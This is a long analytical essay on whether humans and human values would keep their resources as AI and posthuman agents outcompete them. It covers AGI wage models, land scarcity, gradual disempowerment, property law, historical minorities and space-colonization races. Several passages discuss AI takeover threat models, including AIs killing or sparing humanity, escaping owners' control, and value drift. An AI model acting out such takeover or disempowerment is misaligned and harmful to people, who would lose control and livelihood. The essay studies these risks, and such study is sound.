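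Wild mammals' total mass and their share both fell, but by different amounts and for partly different reasons. If wild mammals had kept all 200 million tonnes, the growth of humans and livestock would still have cut their share to about 15 percent. The loss of all but 60 million tonnes cut it further, to about 5 percent. Wild mammals as a group are still far from extinction, though some species may already be too rare to fill their former role in an ecosystem.

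Wild mammals declined even though the figures imply that total mammal biomass nearly tripled, so a ceiling on the total did not force the decline. Our World in Data likewise points out that humans and livestock did not replace wild mammals one for one, because human activity greatly increased total mammal biomass. The increase came from crops, pasture and animal feed, which did wild mammals little good, while farms took over their habitat and hunters and whalers killed them. When the total grows, a group with a falling share can keep what it has in absolute terms, but only if the growth doesn't use up or destroy what the group lives on.

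Livestock did well because humans had a use for them. Wild mammals had nothing to trade with humans and did not own the land they lived on. Humans facing posthumans would start with both labor to sell and property, but how long each would support them is an economic question.

### What would human work be worth?

Restrepo's model of artificial general intelligence (AGI) gives a fairly hopeful answer about labor. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computing power. Each kind of work takes either a person's time or computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more and more of it, unless its price rises without limit. Energy production and logistics are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including the arts and hospitality, is supplementary, because the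 economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of it stays fixed.

Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If all work is of this kind, total output approaches

Y = A(Q + E)

where Q is the supply of computing power, E is the amount of computing power it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker then earns the value of the computing power that her work saves. If the computers needed to replace a bookkeeper could otherwise produce $40 of output an hour, she earns $40 an hour. She still earns $40 after the supply of computing power has grown a millionfold. People who do supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise someone would automate it.

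Labor's share of income is E/(Q + E). E stays fixed while Q grows, so the share tends to zero but wages do not, which is relative extinction without absolute extinction. Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at up to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that figure, ten billion brains would amount to 10²⁸, so if total computing power reached 10⁵⁴, labor would receive about one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

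He also proves that total wages can never fall below their pre-AGI level. Suppose 1 percent of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before AGI. Under constant returns to scale, where halving every input halves the output, this group would produce 1 percent of the pre-AGI output and so earn its pre-AGI wages. A competitive economy already gets as much output as possible from its resources, so the move cannot raise total output. The group must therefore have been earning at least its pre-AGI wages before it moved.

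The guarantee covers only the sum of wages, so workers with a particular skill can still lose. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is plentiful and automation is limited only by algorithms, a skill's wage drops abruptly when machines become able to do the last task that requires it. The guarantee is also relative to wages in an economy with no computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that this leaves open whether workers would gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. They add that great inequality might give the owners of AI enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

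Another familiar reason for optimism is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The modern version rests on opportunity cost. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin write that an AGI might deal with humans as we might deal with helpful ants, because time it spends on one job is time it can't spend on another. They describe Restrepo's paper as a possible formal version of this idea. But Restrepo rejects the stronger hope that machines will leave whole essential fields to people. If only humans did some bottleneck work, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else expanded, which would hold back growth until machines did it too.

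### If land and energy run short

Comparative advantage also sets no lower limit on wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett (2025) argued that a person can always find some job at a low enough wage, but that the wage may not buy enough food to live on. His argument depends on resources that investment can't expand, such as land and energy, which Restrepo's main model leaves out.

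Barnett uses a standard production function, Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where L is labor by humans and AGIs together, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to one. If labor and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay fixed, the wage changes by a factor of n^(−c). For example, with exponents of 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a thousandfold increase in labor and capital cuts the wage by about half.

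| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1 | 501 |
| Wage per worker | 1 | 0.5 |
| Return per machine | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rent per acre | 1 | 501 |

Output rises 500-fold and wages fall by half. Better technology could offset the fall in wages, and here it would only have to double productivity. Barnett thinks this may well happen for many years after AGI arrives, since AGIs would speed up research, but he doubts it can go on forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving much, adding AGIs pushes wages down.

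A worker who needs land to grow her food can now rent only a thousandth as much as before, because her wage has halved while rents have risen 500-fold. In this model, general technological progress doesn't let her rent more land, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. She gains only if progress reduces the amount of land needed to feed her.

In an economy of only humans, wages stop falling at subsistence, because below that level people die or have fewer children, which makes labor scarce again. AGIs that can do any human job would remove this floor, because they could work for little more than the cost of running them, like Hanson's uploads. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

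Restrepo and Barnett disagree mostly about whether anything besides labor and computing power stays scarce. Restrepo concedes that his guarantee fails if the old-fashioned zone must compete with the AGI economy for land or energy, but he expects the damage to be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of both. Thompson and colleagues are less confident, and note that AI would have to substitute for materials, space and energy as well as labor to restore Restrepo's results. Restrepo could easily be right over a few decades, but Barnett's assumption seems safer over the very long run, with a ceiling on resources and technology.

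### Living on wages and living on assets

Restrepo argues that the sum of wages and rents would rise even with scarce land. The sum also rises in the example above. If humans owned all the land, their wages would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 times the original output, while their rents would rise from 0.1 to 50 times the original output. As a group they would be about 70 times richer, but a worker who owned no land would have half her old income.

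Like Hanson, Barnett expects humans to live well without high wages, though he counts on welfare payments and charity as well as dividends. In *Life after work*, a later post on their company's blog, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that wages will collapse while most people become much better off. That is plausible for people who own a lot, but someone who owns nothing would need a share of other people's returns.

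Owning assets may not be enough either, if the cost of staying alive keeps rising. Suppose a family has no wages, spends $10,000 a year on necessities whose price rises by 3 percent a year, and earns 5 percent on its investments. With $500,000, it can live off its investments forever. Its wealth grows by 3 percent a year while the wealth of posthumans who reinvest everything grows by 5 percent, so the family's share tends to zero even though it can always afford necessities. With $450,000, the fund grows for about 90 years, to nearly $3 million, but then the family's spending exceeds its returns and the money runs out 25 years later. If the cost of living rose by 5 percent a year or more, no sum would last forever.

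For most of that time, anyone who tracked the second family's wealth in dollars would have thought it was safe. Anyone who tracked how many years of food and energy the fund could buy would have seen the danger earlier, because that number falls from the first year. At then-current prices, the fund would cover 45 years of necessities at the start but only 20 when its dollar value peaked.

A family that owns its farmland and power supply avoids this problem as long as nobody taxes or seizes them. It can eat what it grows regardless of land prices, and higher land prices make it richer on paper. If it sold the farm, even for a fortune, it would have to buy its food, and its survival would depend on whether its investments kept up with food prices.

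## Would a shrinking minority keep what it owns?

To keep what they own, eudaemonic agents need others to respect their property rights, and Bostrom doubts they could count on that. Fitness-maximizers that became immensely powerful might rob them openly, in a coup or a series of small raids, or get governments to pass laws that favor fitness-maximizers. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects fitness-maximizers to take more than they lose because they are more productive.

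If he is right, a falling share is dangerous in itself. A group could have growing holdings and cheap food and still lose everything once its rivals were strong enough to take it.

### When robbery is possible and when it pays

A strong enough defense might protect a small group for a time, but any fixed advantage runs out eventually if the human share keeps falling towards zero. Assadi counts a strong defensive advantage among the few things that could let a community ignore competitive pressure. Suppose posthumans must spend 1,000 units to overcome each unit that humans spend on defense. If the two sides start with equal holdings, spend the same fraction on fighting, and posthuman holdings grow 3 percentage points a year faster, posthumans can break through after 230 years. An advantage of a million to one would last 460 years.

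But posthumans who could rob humans might not gain by it. If humans own 100 units of resources and spend one of them on defense, posthumans must spend 1,000 units to seize the other 99. However rich they are, they would gain only if an attack took about a tenth as many resources, or if they could get at least ten times as much out of what they seized as out of their own resources. Better technology might well bring about both. Still, a minority's safety depends not only on its share but also on how the resources needed for an attack compare with the value of what the attacker would get.

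Changing the law avoids most of the losses from fighting, and the new law doesn't have to single anyone out. Suppose a government taxes everyone's land at 1 percent of its market value a year. A family with a $500,000 farm pays $5,000. If posthumans want land for computers and drive its price up 500-fold, the tax rises to $2.5 million, far more than anyone could earn by growing wheat there. The family can pay only by giving up 1 percent of its remaining land every year. After a century it has 37 percent of the farm left, and after five centuries less than 1 percent. Posthumans whose holdings grow by 5 percent a year can pay the same 1 percent tax out of that growth.

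### Joining the winning side

Bostrom also sees hope in the fact that intelligent agents, unlike competing plants and animals, can negotiate. In a war over resources, eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximizers would probably form mixed alliances that compete for members, rather than all of one group fighting all of the other.

Weak members of an alliance today have to worry that their partners will turn on them after victory. Bostrom suggests that more advanced minds might be able to make permanent commitments by letting others scan their minds and by using technology to control their own motives. Rival coalitions would then bargain for the support of agents who had not yet joined a side, and some eudaemonic agents would get good terms from the coalition that went on to win. Since the winners could not break the deal, those agents would be secure forever.

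The argument requires eudaemonic agents to have something others want when the bargaining starts. Suppose two posthuman coalitions are competing, and the gap between them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 percent of all resources. A minority with 5 percent of resources could decide the outcome a quarter of the time, while one with 0.05 percent could do so once in 400 times. A coalition might still make a small concession in return for a little help, but a group that expects its share to fall should bargain early.

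Even a successful bargain would protect eudaemonic agents as a kind better than it would protect each of them. If ten eudaemonic groups each picked one of two sides at random, the chance that all ten chose the losing side would be only about one in a thousand, but on average five would. Bostrom also assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone, which he admits is a substantial assumption.

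He does not recommend this route, because a war would waste lives and resources. He also argues that the winning alliance could stay stable only if it had no outside competitors and could prevent new challengers from evolving among its members. It would then be a kind of singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, and he would rather create one directly. In either case, the agreement might protect a minority's holdings without preserving its share, unless the terms also covered future growth.

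### States and markets that no longer need people

People might also lose their property without a coup or a war. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through a long series of small changes, even if no AI system sought power. Their premise is that institutions depend on people and serve them partly for that reason. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore put pressure on institutions by striking, shopping elsewhere or refusing orders, as well as by voting.

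AI would weaken this dependence first in the economy. As labor's share of income falls, workers account for less of total spending, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. Firms also hand more of their decisions to AI, because a firm that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't.

The state's incentives change next. In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from income tax and social security contributions, mostly on wages. If AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, a government that neglected its citizens would lose little revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other natural resources and can ignore their citizens. A government with AI police and officials would also no longer need the cooperation of thousands of people who might refuse to carry out a cruel policy.

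Culture would change too. Ideas that stopped people from working or having children used to die out with the groups that held them, but AI systems that write and spread ideas would remove much of that check. Changes in the three areas would also reinforce one another. For example, companies that grew rich from AI could lobby for laws that favored AI, and those laws would make the companies even richer.

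Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but command a smaller share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. The first could lead to the second because people without influence could not stop decisions that harmed them, such as turning farmland over to data centers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the loss as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. By that standard, a group that keeps its wealth and votes but has lost every recent argument is not yet permanently disempowered.

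The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, bases its argument on who owns the machines. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs earn wages, copying might push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. Humanity's share of income would then stay high, but a small number of owners would receive most of it. The reply concedes that everyone might lose power even if AIs did what their owners wanted, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AIs with bad goals. It also questions why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control, when truthful AI advisers could warn them well in advance.

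This reply answers the simplest version of the argument, since losing a job does not by itself transfer anyone's property to a machine. But it does little for people who own nothing. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labor gives society less reason to care about people and makes those who already have power more secure. Most people could lose what they have while humanity's combined share stayed close to 100 percent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs acting alone, so the first people to lose out would probably lose to other people.

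In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, each change makes the next one worse, and nobody fights back effectively. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that real societies notice what is happening to them, form movements and resist, so the path could branch or reverse. That seems right about the early stages, when strikes and elections still matter, but resistance might be harder later. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that every decision made without people leaves them with less of the skill and standing they need to contest the next one. People could still have the vote but no longer have any power. Humans would not be guaranteed to win an open conflict, either.

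Giving up control of AI might also matter less than it seems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Similarly, a landowner with an honest and competent manager loses nothing by handing over the accounts. The danger is that the manager stops acting for the landowner and the courts no longer hear the landowner's complaints.

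### Would property law last?

Several forecasts assume that courts will keep enforcing property rights. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel predicted that once AI can replace labor, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. The heirs who save the most would end up with nearly all of it. Everyone else would undergo relative extinction, even though the law protected every dollar they owned.

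Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* calls this world implausible because it would be odd for AI to become so capable and still answer to human owners under the property law of 2025. The essay suggests that an AI nobody can control is more realistic, and that ideas about property would probably change as well if AI did produce such abundance. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* argues more generally that most property consists of an entry in a database that a state or company runs. The entry has force because a state can monitor what people do, can use violence, and is willing to act on the owner's behalf. Assuming stable property therefore also means assuming something about who will govern.

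That is a good objection to treating property rights as fixed, but it doesn't show which way they would change. A government might take from the rich and give to everyone else. Posthumans might also want property to be secure, since any of them could become a weak owner later. But they could enforce contracts among themselves and ignore human claims, just as many societies have protected the property of insiders while taking land from outsiders.

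### A billionth of the sunlight

Even if posthumans could take everything and no law stopped them, they might leave humans alone because humans use so little. Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Its disc has an area of πR², where R is its radius, and sunlight at Earth's distance d is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The fraction that reaches Earth is therefore (R/2d)², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a radius of 6,400 kilometers and a distance of 150 million kilometers.

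Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, argued in 2024 that an AI would not necessarily spare Earth just because doing so would take so little of its resources. Suppose an AI builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up one part in 2.2 billion of that light. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77. Billionaires could easily afford to give $77 to any particular person, but they don't give it to everyone who would like it, because they need a reason to. Similarly, the small loss would make it easier for an AI to spare Earth, but the AI would still need a motive. Yudkowsky was arguing against the claim that the solar system is big enough for AIs to ignore Earth, and he is clearly right to reject that claim.

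One possible motive is slight concern for humans, which *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests AIs might acquire from training on human writing. People would probably not let an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no effort. AIs with a similar attitude would leave humanity alive, perhaps in great comfort, but with a minute share of the resources in space, which would be relative but not absolute extinction.

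Others have tried to estimate how much an AI would lose by keeping humans alive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the loss at well under a billionth of long-run resources. Keeping people alive would slow the AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimated that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing humans. The commenter still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent, because an AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat.

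Competition would hardly select against mercy that takes so little of a group's income. If a posthuman group grows by 5 percent a year and gives a billionth of its income to humans, its growth rate drops by 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. An equally efficient rival that started with the same holdings and gave humans nothing would need about 20 billion years to own 2.7 times as much. A group could therefore maximize its fitness in almost every other respect and still spare humanity.

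The delay at the start is a bigger problem. A month's delay is negligible to an agent that cares equally about every future century, but an agent that values each year 5 percent less than the year before would lose about 0.4 percent of everything it values, which is about four million times a billionth. If several groups were racing for unclaimed resources, a month's delay might also determine who got them. And before anyone has expanded into space, Earth's land and energy make up nearly all the available resources.

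Human behavior gives mixed evidence about slight concern. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* pointed to extinct species and Indigenous peoples as evidence that humans often fail to make even small sacrifices for others. Another reader replied that AIs could preserve humanity if they spent the same fraction of their resources on it as people spend on endangered species and historical relics. Conservation spending is on the order of a tenth of a percent of world output, about a million times the fraction at issue. Yet this spending did not stop other people from turning wild mammals' habitat into farms. Slight concern might fail in the same way if only some posthumans felt it.

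A third reader called the arrangement fragile, because humans would die if AIs valued them slightly less and would get a real share of power if AIs valued them slightly more. But an AI willing to devote anything between a billionth and a hundredth of its resources to humans would leave them alive with a share of at most 1 percent, and the top of that range is ten million times the bottom.

Other arguments for mercy appeal to trade or caution. Trade works only if humans have something that posthumans can't get more cheaply elsewhere. Labor may not qualify. One participant in a discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless* objected that the resources that feed a worker might produce more if they were used to run an AI. The argument from caution, which is more speculative, is that AIs might spare humans to show aliens, or later versions of themselves, that they can be trusted. But since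 humans could not bargain or retaliate, treating them well might reveal little about how an AI would treat an equal.

An AI that wanted to keep people alive would not necessarily let them keep their property. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take much more energy than that, but keeping people in sealed habitats could still take far fewer resources than keeping Earth habitable. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* discusses a possibility that would take even less, in which an AI unwilling to give up many resources lets everyone die and later recreates humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Human numbers would fall to zero in the meantime, even if the AI had some concern for humanity's future.

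### Groups that have lost share before

More capable newcomers have often taken over resources. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected examples such as the large animals that died out soon after humans reached their continents and the island birds that died out after mammals arrived. He treated the share of species driven extinct as a separate question from the share of resources captured. His estimates of the share driven extinct ranged from 0 to 67 percent, with a weighted average of 6.69 percent. Most species in such cases survive, but a species counts as surviving even if it has lost nearly all its territory. Animals also have no property rights or allies, so cases from human history are a closer comparison.

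The longest case is the displacement of foragers by farmers. In 1968 the anthropologists Richard Lee and Irven DeVore published rough estimates of how many people lived by hunting and gathering.

| Date | World population | Foragers' share | Number of foragers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 10 million | 100% | 10 million |
| AD 1500 | 350 million | 1% | 3.5 million |
| 1960 | 3 billion | 0.001% | 30,000 |

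Over the first 11,500 years, the foragers' share fell by a factor of 100, but their numbers fell by only about two-thirds. They survived in deserts, dense forests and the Arctic, where farming wasn't worthwhile, and across the whole of Australia, which farmers had not reached. In the next 460 years their numbers fell by more than 99 percent. Ships, guns and commercial ranching had given outsiders the means to take the remaining land and a use for it. A group that survives on resources its competitors don't want is safe only until those competitors find a use for them. These figures include only people who still lived by foraging, though. Many foragers took up farming, and some of their descendants are alive today.

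In 1840, when New Zealand had roughly 80,000 Māori and 2,000 Europeans, many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. Its English text promised Māori undisturbed possession of their lands for as long as they wished to keep them. By 1858 Europeans were in the majority. In the 1860s the colonial government fought several Māori groups and confiscated more than a million hectares. It also set up a court that turned land held in common into titles that individuals could sell, and buyers then acquired much of the remaining land piece by piece. Māori lost land by both routes that Bostrom describes. They now hold about 5 percent of the country's land under Māori title, though individual Māori also own other land.

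Māori numbers eventually recovered. The 1896 census counted about 42,000 Māori, 6 percent of the population, after decades of war, poverty and introduced disease, and many Europeans expected them to die out. The 2023 census counted about 887,000, or 18 percent. Part of the increase reflects intermarriage and a broader definition of who is Māori, but most of it is real growth. A group can therefore lose nearly all its land and still recover in numbers, even after a long decline in its share of the population. Māori owed their recovery partly to growing resistance to disease and to the work of Māori doctors and politicians. New Zealand also gave them seats in parliament from 1867 and, much later, paid compensation for some of the land. The treaty did little to protect Māori when the balance of power shifted, but their descendants could still base claims on it more than a century later.

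Britain's landed families lost share more gently. In the 1870s about 4,200 people owned more than half of England and Wales. They lost control of parliament as more people gained the vote, and parliament raised the top rate of tax on inherited estates from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. Many families sold their estates, and owners demolished more than a thousand country houses in the twentieth century. Yet the writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 percent of England. Their share of national wealth fell much further, because farmland became far less important to the economy. A few families did extremely well, including the Grosvenors, whose fields became the London districts of Mayfair and Belgravia and who are worth about £10 billion.

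These families kept so much partly because the changes came slowly and the law gave them ways to adapt. They could put land in trusts, buy shares in the industries that were overtaking farming, or marry into newly rich families. Their rivals also wanted secure property, and voters were more interested in taxing the rich than in ruining them.

Three cases are too few to show how often a shrinking minority keeps its property. But each of these groups was a small minority at some point, and they fared very differently, so a small share alone does not determine whether a group keeps what it owns. The cases also show that a guarantee made while a group is strong can fail once it is weak. They differ most clearly from the posthuman case in the chance to join the winners. A forager could learn to farm, Māori could vote in the settlers' parliament, and an earl could buy railway shares. Humans could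 buy shares in posthuman firms for as long as the law let them, but they could match posthuman abilities only by uploading or heavily modifying themselves, and would then no longer be present-day humans.

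## How much share would human values lose?

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated labor from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard for their children, the parents supply the values and the guard supplies the labor. Carlsmith thinks biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers once AI can do every job, but human values could still compete if capable AIs acted on them. The relevant measure is then the share of resources controlled by agents with human values, biological or not. How far that share falls depends on how much those values slow the agents down, and for how long.

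### Burning the cosmic commons

The best-known argument for a large loss concerns the cosmic commons, the resources in space that nobody yet owns. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modeled colonists who spread through mostly empty space dotted with oases such as stars. A colony begins with a seed, a craft that lands at an oasis and builds an industry from local resources. The colony then launches its own seeds, but dust and cosmic rays destroy most of them on the way. The first seed to land at an oasis keeps it, because property rights would be hard to enforce against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

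If a colony has built up resources R, each seed costs C, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the trip, the colony founds on average

G = R / (C × A)

new colonies. Waiting longer raises R, but it also delays the next generation. Selection at the frontier favors whatever combination of waiting time, flight distance and flight speed moves a lineage outward fastest, as long as G is at least one.

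Hanson's first result is that G is exactly one at the frontier. Suppose each frontier colony founded ten new ones and its resources doubled every year. A colony could then launch its seeds 3.3 years earlier, with a tenth of the resources, and still replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. Launches keep getting earlier until no frontier colony has any surplus to trade for speed. All the growth at the oases then goes into replacing seeds that die between them.

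The same pressure shapes the seeds. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the trip, a seed with half the risk per light-year has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. Colonists would spend up to a million times as many resources on it.

Colonists who fall behind don't settle down, because they have inherited their ancestors' preferences and want to catch up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. Colonists at the frontier use up everything that supports rapid growth and skip what takes too long to exploit, which may include most starlight. A slower wave of colonists might live on these leftovers. But volume grows with the cube of distance, so a wave that moves at less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed reaches less than half as much space.

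Hanson was trying to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources and no aliens. His model assumes that technology has stopped improving and that colonization has gone on long enough for selection to dominate. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he gave at least a 5 percent chance that similar assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now.

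That later work also leaves more room for human values. A colony can leave a few settlers behind when its seeds depart, and selection acts only weakly against leaving them because it takes few resources. The settlers could develop their oasis and then fill the empty ones nearby. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, so whoever settles first can stay. A group's eventual share of a region therefore depends on how much of the frontier it made up and how often it left settlers.

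Suppose agents with human values make up 10 percent of the frontier and settle every oasis they reach, while their rivals settle only one in ten. Of every 100 oases, agents with human values reach 10 and settle all 10, while their rivals reach 90 and settle 9. If both then fill the empty oases at the same pace, agents with human values end up with about 53 percent of the region. Wanting to live somewhere could be an advantage against rivals who only want to move on, as long as the group doesn't lose its place at the frontier by settling.

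### Expand first, spend later

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, argued in 2012 that a group could keep human values without losing its place in that future. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that begin to colonize an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and writers have since used *locust-like values* for any such values. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand at almost full speed until they reached the farthest galaxies, and only then use their resources for good lives.

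Carrying the instructions to switch would slow the Eudaimonians slightly. A probe that can cross space and build more probes has to carry an AI, astronomical records and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data. Shulman guessed that the instructions might add a billionth to that. They could even be a simple command to obey later orders from behind the frontier. Since data storage might account for only a small part of a probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, a distance light covers in less than four days.

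The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so free resources are limited. If they extended forever, even a trillionth would eventually be too much. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) puts the limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years, even for a probe that travels at the speed of light. The limit also determines when the Eudaimonians should stop saving. As the reachable universe fills up, resources spent on speed win less and less new territory, and they win none once the last galaxies are claimed.

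How much the Eudaimonians lose depends heavily on the size of the penalty. In one of Shulman's examples, the civilizations start 10 light-years apart. The slower one can win a galaxy only if it starts closer to that galaxy than its rival does, by more than the distance it falls behind on the way. This head start is at most 10 light-years, for galaxies directly away from its rival. If we ignore chance delays and the expansion of space, the slower civilization gets the following shares of everything within 10 billion light-years.

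| Speed penalty | Distance behind after 10 billion light-years | Slower civilization's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 49.96% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 light-year | 46% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 light-years | 12.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 light-years | 0.01% |

Shulman's estimate could be too low by a factor of 100 without much harm, but not by a factor of 10,000. Chance would reduce the loss, because if random delays are much larger than the penalty, each side wins about half of the contested galaxies. Shulman expects meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars to matter far more than the 0.01 light-year penalty.

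Starting late is more dangerous than sending slow probes. If the Eudaimonians spent ten years debating what to build, they would just be leaving home when Locusts moving at nearly the speed of light arrived. To avoid this, they would have to postpone the debate as well as the spending.

If two groups start from the same place, they are equally close to every destination. Sandberg finds that the group with more resources can then send the same probes to the same destinations slightly faster and take everything, so a 51 to 49 split could become 100 to 0. The poorer group might avoid this through secrecy or by concentrating on a few targets. Gathering more resources from nearby stars first also helps. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources crosses 200 light-years in 240 years, while its rival would take 361 years without this step and 214 with it.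 The richer group could do the same, but its advantage disappears once both groups reach the top speed that dust and radiation allow.

Sandberg's results also suggest that expansion need not burn much of the commons. If a civilization turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest into launch energy with perfect efficiency, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Burning half the mass gets them to 87 percent of light speed, burning 90 percent gets them to 99.5 percent, and burning 99 percent adds only another half a percentage point. The highest speed Sandberg considers would take about 100 million times the resources needed for 87 percent. If one solar system is enough for the slower launch, the fastest would use 100 million systems, out of roughly 10²² stars within reach. His probes also jump directly between galaxies, so selection has far fewer generations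 to act on than in Hanson's model.

One exception is that two rivals at the top speed might use any amount of resources on extra probes, because each probe is another chance to win. Sandberg adds that groups can no longer coordinate once they are far apart, so bad ground rules at the start could still lead to enormous waste.

Hanson largely agreed with Shulman in a comment on the post. He wrote that a group that controls much of the early frontier can control much of what remains unburned if it competes as hard as everyone else and uses only the oases that have fallen too far behind to matter. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

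Another reader raised harder problems. The probes' goals might mutate, and mutants that never stopped to create happiness would spread faster. Settlers might have to spend everything they had on defense. And perhaps nobody would give probes a benevolent purpose that didn't help the builders. Shulman replied to the last point that launching the first probes takes a huge collective effort, and that few people would support a plan to create Locusts. On defense, he noted that interstellar distances are large, and that settlers under threat could use their resources quickly instead of saving them for trillions of years.

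His answer to mutation was that computers can compare copies and correct errors. Suppose each copy of an instruction has a one in a million chance of corruption. If a probe carries three independent copies and follows the majority, the chance that two or more are corrupt is about three in a trillion. That deals with copying errors, but an AI that designs a more capable successor must also ensure that the successor understands the instruction in the same way. If each redesign had a 99.9 percent chance of preserving the original values, 99 percent of lineages would still have them after ten redesigns and 37 percent after a thousand. The Eudaimonians would therefore do best to finish improving their AI before launching it, but that would risk a late start.

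### Can good values copy any strategy?

Shulman's argument is an instance of a general premise about AI that Paul Christiano proposed in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The premise is that whatever an AI with bad values might do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence, like money, can be used later for almost any purpose. The assumption implies that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage and can expect to keep roughly the share they start with.

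The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof about certain symmetric games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method. Competition over the future is much messier than these games. Christiano meant the assumption to be adopted for the sake of argument, and Carlsmith thinks it may well be false in important ways.

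Locust-like values are Carlsmith's main example. If colonists could expand 1 percent faster by burning most of every galaxy they reached, they would claim about 3 percent more volume in the same time. Agents who wanted to use the galaxies would therefore burn at most about 3 percent of them for the extra speed, unless they risked losing territory to a rival. That is true whether they wanted to fill the galaxies with happy people or, like the AI in a standard thought experiment, with paperclips. Locust-like agents have no use for the leftovers, so they would burn everything and arrive first. The Eudaimonians could match them only as long as the territory they gained was worth more to them than the resources they burned.

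Moral constraints could also be a handicap. An agent that won't lie, cheat or steal has fewer strategies than one that will. Some strategies might create suffering or tyranny, which an agent with good values would count as a loss even if the strategy worked.

Agents who care about biological humans must protect them, and a rival with no such dependents has fewer weak points. Feeding and housing humans would use very few resources in the long run, but a rival could demand far more by threatening to kill them.

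Another handicap is caring about value drift, the gradual change of values from one generation of agents to the next. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors want can copy and redesign itself without checking the results. Several countries founded colonies that later broke away and became very powerful, and a country that had insisted on loyal colonies might have founded fewer. But selection doesn't favor complete indifference, because it can't act on traits that an agent's successors don't inherit. The most competitive level of care is probably somewhere in between, and it may be too low to preserve human values.

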